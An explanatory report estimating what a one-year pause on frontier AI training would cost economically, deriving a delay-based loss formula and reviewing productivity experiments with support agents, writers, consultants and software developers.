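# What an AI pause would cost: the evidence from productivity studies and growth projections

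## What a frontier pause gives up and how to calculate it

An AI pause is a halt on training AI models more capable than those that already exist, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The most capable models at any time are called frontier models, and a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them with thousands of specialised chips. People who want a pause say it would allow time to make such systems safe. Others reply that it would also hold back medicines, discoveries and economic growth. Judging that objection requires estimating how much people would lose if training of stronger models stopped for a year.

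In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a short forum post from September 1, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked what would happen if frontier training stopped but nearly everything downstream carried on. How much lower would economic growth be over one year, five years or longer, and how much more slowly would AI itself improve? Charlie_Guthmann had seen no great analysis of the question. In this scenario, anyone can download a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Fable or OpenAI's Astra. Teams can fine-tune it (train it a little further), using perhaps a hundredth of the original computing power per year, and improve the software through which it uses tools and works on long tasks. Companies can reorganise their work around it, and engineers can make it cheaper to run.

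A firm that profits from AI today does so with models that a pause would leave in place, so a pause would not, on its face, take those profits away. There are now a couple of attempts to estimate the cost of a pause directly, but most people who argue about the cost borrow a figure from studies of AI at work or from projections of AI's effect on the economy. Those figures measure other things, and converting them into the cost of a pause takes some arithmetic.

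### The pauses under discussion

The measures proposed in 2026 range from two weeks to forever. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a longer wait of the same kind, initially 60 to 90 days. Neither wait stops training, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a real pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued that slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

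Other proposals would stop frontier development. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives as its simplest option a temporary halt on improving frontier models until better rules are ready. In December Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would halt progress, potentially for decades. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

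In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI development, but didn't say how long any slowdown should last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that nobody has settled which conditions should end an international limit. Unless we know when a halt would end, we can calculate its running cost but not its total cost.

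### The reference pause

Numbers from different studies can be compared only if they are applied to the same pause. The reference pause is a one-year halt on training models stronger than today's. Existing models stay in use, and their spread into firms, products and working habits, called diffusion, continues. So does everything on Charlie_Guthmann's list. Lagging companies may train models up to the level of today's best. *AI breakout time*, a plan for an enforceable pause modelled on the old nuclear deal with Iran, offers this version and a stricter one that would freeze each company at its own level.

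*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pacing policies, reports that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading frontier stood still.

Actual proposals would cost either more or less than this. Slotkin's would also stop new data centres, which would leave companies with less capacity to run their existing models. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that, so companies could not train new models even as good as existing ones. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the treaty's downsides.

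The AI Futures Project's stopgap could instead reduce the loss, because one way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45 percent of an AI company's computing power and research gets the rest, so customers would have more than twice as much computing power for running existing models during the halt. The reference pause doesn't specify what companies do with the chips they free up. If they rent them to customers, that would offset part of the loss during the pause.

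### What to count

Most of the figures that could be used to estimate what a pause gives up measure output or productivity. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises when firms get more out of the same people and machines, but not when they just buy more machines. Heavy spending on data centres can therefore raise GDP and labour productivity while TFP hardly moves, which is one reason two studies of "AI's effect on productivity" can report different results and both be right.

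Gains can also be either level effects or growth effects. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If AI lifts an economy's output from 100 to 102 and growth then returns to its usual 2 percent a year, that is a level effect. If AI raises growth to 3 percent a year from then on, that is a growth effect.

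The cost of a pause is the forgone benefit: the gap between output without the pause and output with it, summed over time. If Yₜ is GDP in year t without the pause, Pₜ is GDP in the same year with it, and r is the discount rate, then

cost = Σ (Yₜ − Pₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Discounting gives later money less weight. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains that this makes sense because people can invest money they receive earlier, and because those who receive it later will tend to be richer and benefit less from each dollar. He does not extend this argument to wellbeing, and counts a year of good life the same whenever it comes.

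That difference matters for AI because GDP measures some of its largest potential benefits poorly. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. GDP would include sales of such a cure and the work of the people it saved, but it would leave out most of the harm a year's delay would do to patients. A calculation in GDP therefore covers only the economic loss.

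### The delay rule

Suppose AI would eventually raise the level of output by some percentage G, and a pause makes the whole rise happen d years later. The total loss is then

loss = G × d

in units of one year's GDP. It makes no difference whether the rise is fast or slow, smooth or jerky.

To see why, suppose a 2 percent gain arrives in four equal steps, so that output is 0.5 percent higher in year one, 1 percent in year two, 1.5 percent in year three and 2 percent from year four on. A one-year delay lowers output by 0.5 percent in each of those four years and by nothing afterwards, for a total loss of 2 percent of a year's GDP. If the entire gain instead arrives at the start of year seven, a one-year delay lowers output by 2 percent in that year only, so the total loss is the same.

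The general proof has the same form. If g(t) is the gain at time t without the pause, the gain with the pause is g(t − d), and the loss is the area between the two curves. Each thin horizontal slice of that area is d years wide, because each increment of the gain comes d years late. The heights of the slices add up to G, so the loss is d × G.

Ord derives the same result for the value of humanity's whole future. Moving the curve of that value over time slightly earlier changes its total by roughly the final level minus the present level, multiplied by the length of the shift. A delay changes the total by the same amount in the opposite direction. The shape of the curve between its two ends doesn't affect the answer, which is useful here because forecasters disagree about when AI's gains will arrive more than about almost anything else.

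The rule leaves out discounting and the growth of the rest of the economy. These partly cancel, since a gain that arrives later is a share of a larger economy. If the discount rate is two percentage points above the growth rate, delaying a gain that would have come in ten years costs about 18 percent less than the rule gives. For gains expected within a few years, the correction is small enough to ignore.

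A bigger correction comes from the models that are already here. Part of AI's eventual gain needs only that firms make better use of them, and a pause leaves that part alone. Call the fraction of a projected gain that requires models better than today's the dependence share, s. The loss becomes

loss = s × G × d

With a gain of 2 percent, a delay of one year and a dependence share of one half, the loss is 0.02 × 1 × 0.5, or 1 percent of one year's GDP. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, this is a one-time loss of $300 billion. Treating the 2 percent as a yearly loss and adding it up over a decade would give 20 percent, which is twenty times too high.

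Of the three quantities, s is the hardest to estimate. It could be low even for a large G if firms are still years away from using existing models well, but it is close to 1 if the gain comes mainly from tasks that no current model can do.

The delay d is the time by which the benefits slip, which can differ from the length of the rule that causes it. Lifland (2026) modelled several of the proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in the models would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, because the waits add up from one model to the next. Holding back a single large training run for six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both estimates are medians from a model with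 very wide uncertainty, but the point that d can differ from the length of the rule does not depend on their exact values. For the reference pause, d = 1 is a starting point.

Firms can shrink d as well. A company that needs until 2030 to reorganise its work around a new kind of model loses little if the model comes out in 2028 instead of 2027.

### When AI raises the growth rate

Interrupting a growth effect costs much more. Suppose steadily better models raise annual growth from 2 percent to 3 percent, and a pause removes the extra percentage point for one year. An economy that started at 100 finishes that year at 102 instead of 103. Growth then returns to 3 percent, but from a lower base, so output stays about 1 percent lower in every later year until a period of faster growth makes up the difference.

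Over ten years the shortfall comes to about 10 percent of a year's GDP, and over thirty years to about 30 percent. If it never closes, and the discount rate is again two points above the growth rate, the discounted total is about half a year's GDP, compared with 1 percent in the worked example above. Any estimate of a pause's cost therefore depends on whether AI is assumed to give the economy a one-time increase in GDP or lasting faster growth, and this assumption can easily affect the result more than any dispute about the size of the one-time increase.

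The delay rule still holds if G is the gain at the end of the period considered. After twenty years of an extra percentage point of annual growth, AI has raised output by roughly 20 percent, and a one-year delay has cost roughly 20 percent of a year's GDP. Only the part of the extra growth that depends on better models counts. If half of the extra growth would have continued with existing models, a one-year delay leaves output permanently half a percent lower.

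Ord distinguishes delays of this kind from slow-downs, in which progress is permanently slower and falls further behind every year. A one-year halt would become a slow-down only if it did lasting damage to the research, for instance by driving investors or researchers out of the field.

### Four tests for a borrowed number

A figure from a study or a projection has to pass four tests before it can be used as G. Few figures pass all four, and it helps to know which test a figure fails.

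1. Does it measure better models, or merely access to some model? Typical workplace experiments give one group of people an AI tool and compare them with a group that has none. The difference is the value of having AI at all. Under the reference pause everybody keeps the tool, and the loss is the difference between this year's model and the one that would have replaced it.

2. Does it cover the economy or only a task? If AI halves the time it takes to write a memo, and memos fill 5 percent of the working week, the saving is 2.5 percent of the week. Going from tasks to GDP takes a further rule, usually Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the affected share of costs by the saving on it.

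3. Does it identify cause and effect? Firms that adopt AI early may have better managers and would have grown faster anyway. Random assignment deals with this problem, while a comparison of adopters with everyone else does not. A projection cannot pass this test by itself, because its causal claims are only as good as the studies behind its inputs.

4. Does it allow for catching up after the pause? A halt on training does not stop chip factories, and researchers can go on thinking. Some of the lost ground may come back quickly once training resumes.

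The loss from a pause could be much smaller if AI companies catch up afterward. In Gan's model, a company's computing power keeps growing while development is paused, so the company resumes with more of it and reaches each later milestone faster. Gan's scenario has computing power doubling every six months and covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. If a 12-month pause came at the start of that period, Gan's equations imply that the last milestone would arrive only about five months late. For gains that depend on that milestone, d would be about 0.4 rather than 1, and the 1 percent loss in the worked example would shrink to about 0.4 percent. The delay is longer for earlier milestones, and the first one after the pause arrives a full year late.

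These numbers come from a scenario that Gan built on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. People concerned about safety have long worried about this mechanism. *We're not ready*, an essay from an earlier round of the debate, warns that if a ban on large training runs let algorithms keep improving and hardware keep accumulating, progress after the ban might be far faster than if nobody had paused. That rapid catch-up would lower the economic cost of a pause but could also undo part of its purpose. A halt on data centres like the one Slotkin wants would work against both effects. In Gan's equations, if computing power stands still during the pause and then resumes its usual growth, every later milestone arrives twelve months late.

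## Experiments with support agents, writers and consultants

People still cite three studies of work done between 2020 and 2023 to show how much AI raises workers' productivity. The studies cover customer support, professional writing and management consulting, and each compared people who had a language model with people who didn't. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, all from OpenAI and now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical evidence.

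### Support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent diagnosing the problem. In the autumn of 2020 the company began giving agents a tool based on GPT-3. During chats, the tool suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore, and sometimes linked to the company's technical documents.

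No lottery decided who got the tool. Agents first needed a three-hour training session, and the supplier had only two people to run them, so access spread unevenly even within a team. In October 2020 about 5 percent of a typical team had the tool, and by January 2021 about 70 percent did. This staggered rollout let the researchers compare how each agent's work changed on getting the tool with how other agents' work changed over the same months. Their equation was

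yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of issues that agent i resolved per hour in month t. The term δ captures whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and α captures the agent's own lasting ability. X is experience in the job, and ε is noise. AI equals 1 once the agent has the tool, so β is the gain from having it.

These corrections reduce the estimated gain from almost half to 15 percent. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it, but they were already resolving 2.0 an hour before getting it. Adjusting only for month and location gives a gain of 24 percent, and the 15 percent estimate also adjusts for the individual agent and for experience. Agents with the tool finished each chat about 9 percent sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction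 hardly changed.

The gains varied widely with skill and experience. Agents in the bottom fifth by skill resolved 36 percent more issues an hour, while those in the top fifth had no measurable gain and did slightly worse on quality. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job did not gain at all. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

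This is because the supplier trained the model on the company's past chats, labelled by whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by the best performers. Good agents do things that are hard to write down in a manual, such as asking more questions before proposing a fix and calming angry customers. The model learned these patterns and suggested them to novices during chats, whereas a manager could review only a few chats a week. The best agents had little to learn from the model because it suggested what they already did.

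Two further findings fit this explanation. After the tool arrived, weaker agents' messages became more like those of strong agents, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. When the software crashed, agents who had used it for a few months still worked faster than they had before getting it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the first finding as only suggestive because the topics of the chats may also have changed, and the second is noisy because outages were rare.

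If this is right, a good part of the 15 percent gain came from spreading knowledge that some workers at the company already had. A pause on frontier training would do little to stop such gains, because firms that have not yet spread their best workers' habits could still do so with the models they have.

### Writers

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated editing program, so that both groups put in the same effort.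 Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used AI, and participants earned bonuses for good grades.

Participants with ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for those without it. The researchers estimated that access cut the time by 40 percent and raised grades by 18 percent. Weak writers improved their grades most, while good writers kept theirs and saved time.

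ChatGPT did most of the writing. A third of the group with access said they handed in its first answer unedited. Those who did edit were active for only about three minutes on average after pasting the text in, and those who edited longer did not get better grades. The graders also marked some raw ChatGPT output, and it scored at least as well as the work of participants who used the chatbot. So the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed mainly because both handed in the chatbot's work.

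This differs from the support case in a way that matters for a pause, because if the human adds almost nothing, the model determines the quality of the result. A better model should then raise that quality directly, although how much a better press release is worth is a separate question.

### Consultants

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants below management level. Some got no AI, some got the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and some got GPT-4 with a short course on how to use it. That version was almost three years old when a journal published the study in March 2026.

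About half the consultants were given 18 small tasks involved in developing a new shoe for a neglected market, such as brainstorming ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of the tasks than the control group and worked about 25 percent faster. Human graders scored their answers about 32 percent higher.

The quality figure is less reliable than it looks. The improvement was only 17 to 19 percent when GPT-4 did the grading, and 12 to 14 percent when people trained in footwear design rated the creativity of the shoe ideas. Higher grades also can't be converted directly into money, because nobody knows whether a client would pay a third more for an answer that scores 5.8 out of 10 instead of 4.4.

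The other half worked on a business case that the researchers and the firm had designed to be too hard for GPT-4 on its own. The consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 percent got it right, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 alone and 60 percent of those with GPT-4 and the course. On average, access to AI lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. Graders who did not know the right answer still found the AI users' recommendations more coherent, including the wrong ones.

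The researchers call this pattern the "jagged frontier". Two tasks can look equally hard to a consultant even though the model can do only one of them. The team tested and adjusted the tasks beforehand to make sure which kind each one was. An ordinary week of consulting contains an unknown mix of both kinds, so neither result shows how much GPT-4 would have helped in one.

### Have the gains grown?

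The largest recent trial in one of these occupations took place at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half had an assistant, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat.

The gains were small. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 8.2 percent faster but finished the chat only 1.1 percent faster, saving about six seconds. Customers gave slightly better ratings and came back with the same problem as often as before. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and the researchers estimate that using them in every chat would have cut chat time by 4.2 percent. That is still half of what the GPT-3 tool achieved in technical support, even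 though these agents were new and should have had the most to gain.

This does not mean that AI became less useful between 2020 and 2024. The Alibaba agents handled refunds and late parcels in chats of under eight minutes, and the assistant could offer customers only what company rules already allowed. As in the GPT-3 study, weaker agents benefited most. The top fifth did worse, with lower ratings and more repeat contacts. They also switched more between chats and took longer to reply when they used the assistant, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted routines that had worked well.

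For writing and business problems there are newer trials too, several of them summarised by aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the literature that covers work up to March 2026. Leaving aside trials with programmers, the nearest to the older studies are these:

- Ju and Aral had 2,310 people make advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Teams with an AI were about 73 percent more productive per worker on the text, though human pairs did better on images.
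- Dell'Acqua and another group of colleagues studied 776 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble who were developing product ideas. AI improved the solutions of both individuals and teams.
- Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem and let some of them use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Scores rose by 0.83 standard deviations among people with higher education and by 1.24 among those with less.

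The higher Argentine figures are not evidence of progress since Noy and Zhang's experiment, in which participants improved their grades by 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people in one particular group differ from each other, and the two experiments used different people and tasks. Every comparison of this kind has the same problem. The newer trials give no clear sign that gains have grown with newer models, and they couldn't even if gains had grown, because too much else changed along with the model. None of them used a model from 2026.

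### Why a task gain is not an output gain

Companies report much smaller productivity gains from AI than task speedups of 15 to 40 percent would suggest. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. According to aleximas's summary, the executives' answers implied that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and by about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They expected roughly twice those gains in 2026. The gap exists partly because many firms had barely started using AI, but there are other reasons.

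Researchers choose tasks that suit an experiment. Noy and Zhang needed short assignments that strangers could complete from written instructions, which ruled out work that required knowledge of a particular company or careful fact-checking, the things ChatGPT was worst at. Participants rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 in the experiment, but people who were using it in their jobs two weeks later rated it 3.7. Noy and Zhang expect the direct gains to be smaller in the real economy.

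Workers also spend much of their time on tasks the tool does not help with. At Alibaba, identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by less than a tenth. Agents could spend much of the remaining time getting a seller or another system to approve the solution. The tool cut the time spent identifying the problem by 8.2 percent, or about three seconds, and agents saved a few more seconds by replying faster later in the chat.

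Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could answer the same number of questions with 12 percent fewer working hours. Customers do not necessarily have more questions because answers come faster, although some who used to avoid the long wait may now get in touch. If demand stays the same, the company cuts its costs, but GDP rises only when the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. The economy will gain less if they find new work slowly or end up in less productive jobs, as the National Academies point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025).

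Finally, a gain for one firm can be a loss for another. A better advertisement may win customers from a competitor without increasing total sales. In seven field experiments by Fang and colleagues, which aleximas also describes, customer service chatbots raised sales by 16 percent, but some of those sales may have come at the expense of other shops. Similarly, a carefully written letter used to show that the sender had made an effort, but Noy and Zhang note that it loses this value once anyone can produce one in seconds.

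Measuring profits instead of grades avoids some of these difficulties. Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4, available through WhatsApp, and tracked 640 of them for five months. On average, the adviser had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those that had been struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse. This is the reverse of the pattern among the support agents, and it suggests that good answers on a consulting task don't necessarily lead to higher profits.

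### Why the experiments may understate the gains

A serious objection is that these experiments added a new tool to an existing job and measured what happened over minutes, weeks or at most months. The software company gave its support agents only one training session and did not redesign the department around the tool. With time, a firm might hire differently, let novices take harder cases or move its best people to work that the model cannot do.

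The 15 percent productivity gain leaves out some benefits that had already appeared. Customers of agents with the GPT-3 tool asked to speak to a manager about 25 percent less often. New agents with the tool were also less likely to quit, and replacing an American agent costs $10,000 to $20,000. The estimate for quitting is less reliable than the one for productivity, because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

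Historically, when a technology has been useful almost everywhere, firms have also had to spend time and money first on learning and reorganising, which the statistics do not count as output. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Large gains also depend on training workers to judge what AI produces and on changing how they work, according to the OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025). In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited by aleximas, only 36 percent of workers felt properly trained to use AI.

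So the eventual gain G could well be larger than the experiments suggest, but this is a weak argument against the reference pause, because firms can go on reorganising while it lasts. If the missing gains come from learning to use existing models properly, they make G larger and the dependence share s smaller, so the loss s × G × d need not rise. The argument would work only if firms are waiting for better models before they reorganise, or if the new way of working requires a model that can do whole jobs that current models cannot. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

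### The tests

These studies are good evidence of cause and effect. Noy and Zhang, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and Ni and colleagues all assigned AI at random. The GPT-3 study did not, but it compared each agent's performance over time, and a small randomised pilot at the same company gave similar results. None of the studies covers a whole economy or provides evidence about catching up after a pause.

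The clearest shortcoming of these experiments is that they don't measure the effect of better models, since they all compare working with AI to working without it. The 15 percent gain in customer support and the 40 percent saving in writing time would both continue during the reference pause, so neither counts toward its cost.

To measure the cost of a pause, an experiment would have to give one group today's best model and another group the model that would have replaced it a year later. The first group should also get a year of improvements to software and fine-tuning, since a pause would allow both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to this comparison, though by accident. Agents who joined later got a more recently updated version of the tool, and their first-month gains were about the same as those of earlier agents. But this comparison covers only a few months of updates to a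 single product.

Researchers cannot yet test next year's model, so they have to compare older models with newer ones and assume that progress continues at a similar rate. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did this by randomly assigning professionals one of thirteen models.

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose agents resolve 100 issues without AI, 115 with today's model and 118 with next year's. The full gain G is 18 percent, but only 3 of the 18 points need the new model, so s is one sixth. A one-year delay would lose 3 percent of a year's support work. If support work made up 1 percent of all costs in a $30 trillion economy, the loss would be $9 billion by Hulten's theorem. Using the 15 percent gain from the with-and-without comparison would give $45 billion, five times as much.

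The comparison would also have to include work that today's models do badly. On the brand problem, 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI answered correctly. If a later model had brought the consultants with AI up to that level, the improvement over GPT-4 would have been 19 percentage points, and a trial limited to the shoe tasks would not have measured it.

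## Experiments with software developers

The measured effect of AI has changed more between generations of models for programming than for support work, writing or consulting. The first trials, in 2022, tested a tool that completed a programmer's next few lines. By early 2026, many developers were giving whole tasks to agents, which are programs that let a model edit files, run the code and fix its own errors with little supervision.

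### The early trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from the early summer of 2022 with 95 hired freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan. They all had to write the same simple web server in JavaScript, and those who finished sooner earned more. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, could use GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on an OpenAI model that suggests code as the programmer types. The experiment measured how long each programmer took to produce a program that passed twelve automatic tests.

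Programmers took 71 minutes on average to write a simple web server with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 56 percent. Only 35 people in each group finished, and the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) ran from 21 to 89 percent. The task also suited Copilot, because its training data probably included many similar programs and the programmers didn't have to understand a large body of existing code first.

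*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomised trials of Copilot that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023. The trials covered 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. The main measure was the number of pull requests, which are packages of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. Developers who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests per week.

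The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. The separate estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. The researchers left out another Accenture trial because layoffs had affected 42 percent of its participants and nobody had recorded who used Copilot. Including that trial, with a guess about who used Copilot, lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent.

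One reason for the imprecision is that many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft only 8.5 percent of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers therefore divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in adoption:

effect on users = difference in output / difference in share using Copilot

If offering Copilot to a group of developers raises their average output by 5 percent and the share who use it by 20 percentage points, the estimated effect on those who used it because of the offer is 5 / 0.20, or 25 percent. Dividing by a small share also magnifies noise in the output figures.

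Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too.

### METR's 2025 trial

A weakness of counting pull requests is that a developer can split the same work into more of them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long each one took. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

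The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. They estimated how long each would take with AI and without it, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time. METR paid them $150 an hour. The result was the percentage change in time:

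S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers took an estimated 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The slowdown in the raw averages was larger, at 34 percent, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates, and the 19 percent figure corrects for this.

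The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts who had read a detailed description of the trial were further off. The 34 economists predicted an average saving of 39 percent, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they misjudged the AI's effect more than the tasks themselves. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial, by contrast, underestimated the benefit of Copilot, guessing that it had improved their productivity by 35 percent. Because self-reports can be wrong in either direction, reducing them by a fixed percentage won't correct them.

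Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They also slowed down more on tasks they knew well. Similarly, the most skilled support agents gained nothing from their AI tool.

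Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. They also thought better prompting, better software around the model or fine-tuning on a project's code might produce a speedup even with early-2025 models. The reference pause allows all three, so a later speedup would not by itself show that developers had needed better models.

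### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then, many open-source developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

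| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs, which are easy to misread, mean that tasks took less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, when it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Both of the later intervals include zero, however.

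METR calls the new data an unreliable signal. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less by refusing.

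The measured speedup is too small because the missing tasks are the ones on which AI saves the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on each of the other two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 74, or 26 percent. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial finds a saving of only 10 percent. The trial also lacks AI's keenest users, which biases the result in the same direction. METR thinks the bias is limited, since most developers and tasks were unaffected, but still thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

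It is harder to tell whether other flaws bias the estimate up or down. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and had trouble saying how long each task took. Some did not finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. The finished work could also differ, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation the developer added.

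Something similar but much milder happened at Microsoft in 2023. As AI becomes more useful, it is harder to find developers willing to work without it, and those who agree are less typical. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or setting the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but they would be even more likely to refuse to take part.

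An experiment to estimate the economic cost of a pause would have to compare a new model with last year's. That comparison could avoid much of this difficulty, since developers would presumably mind using an older model less than using none.

### What workers report

A survey can estimate AI's effect without a comparison group. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

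Speed and value differ because people take on extra work when AI makes it faster. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to make a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand, and AI does not speed up the rest of the week's work. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks, an apparent speedup of 3.9 times. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work is only slightly more valuable than it would have been without AI.

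METR gives several reasons to doubt even the value figures. Participants in its 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew that result, reported smaller gains than any other group, though their work may also differ. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could review the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views about AI.

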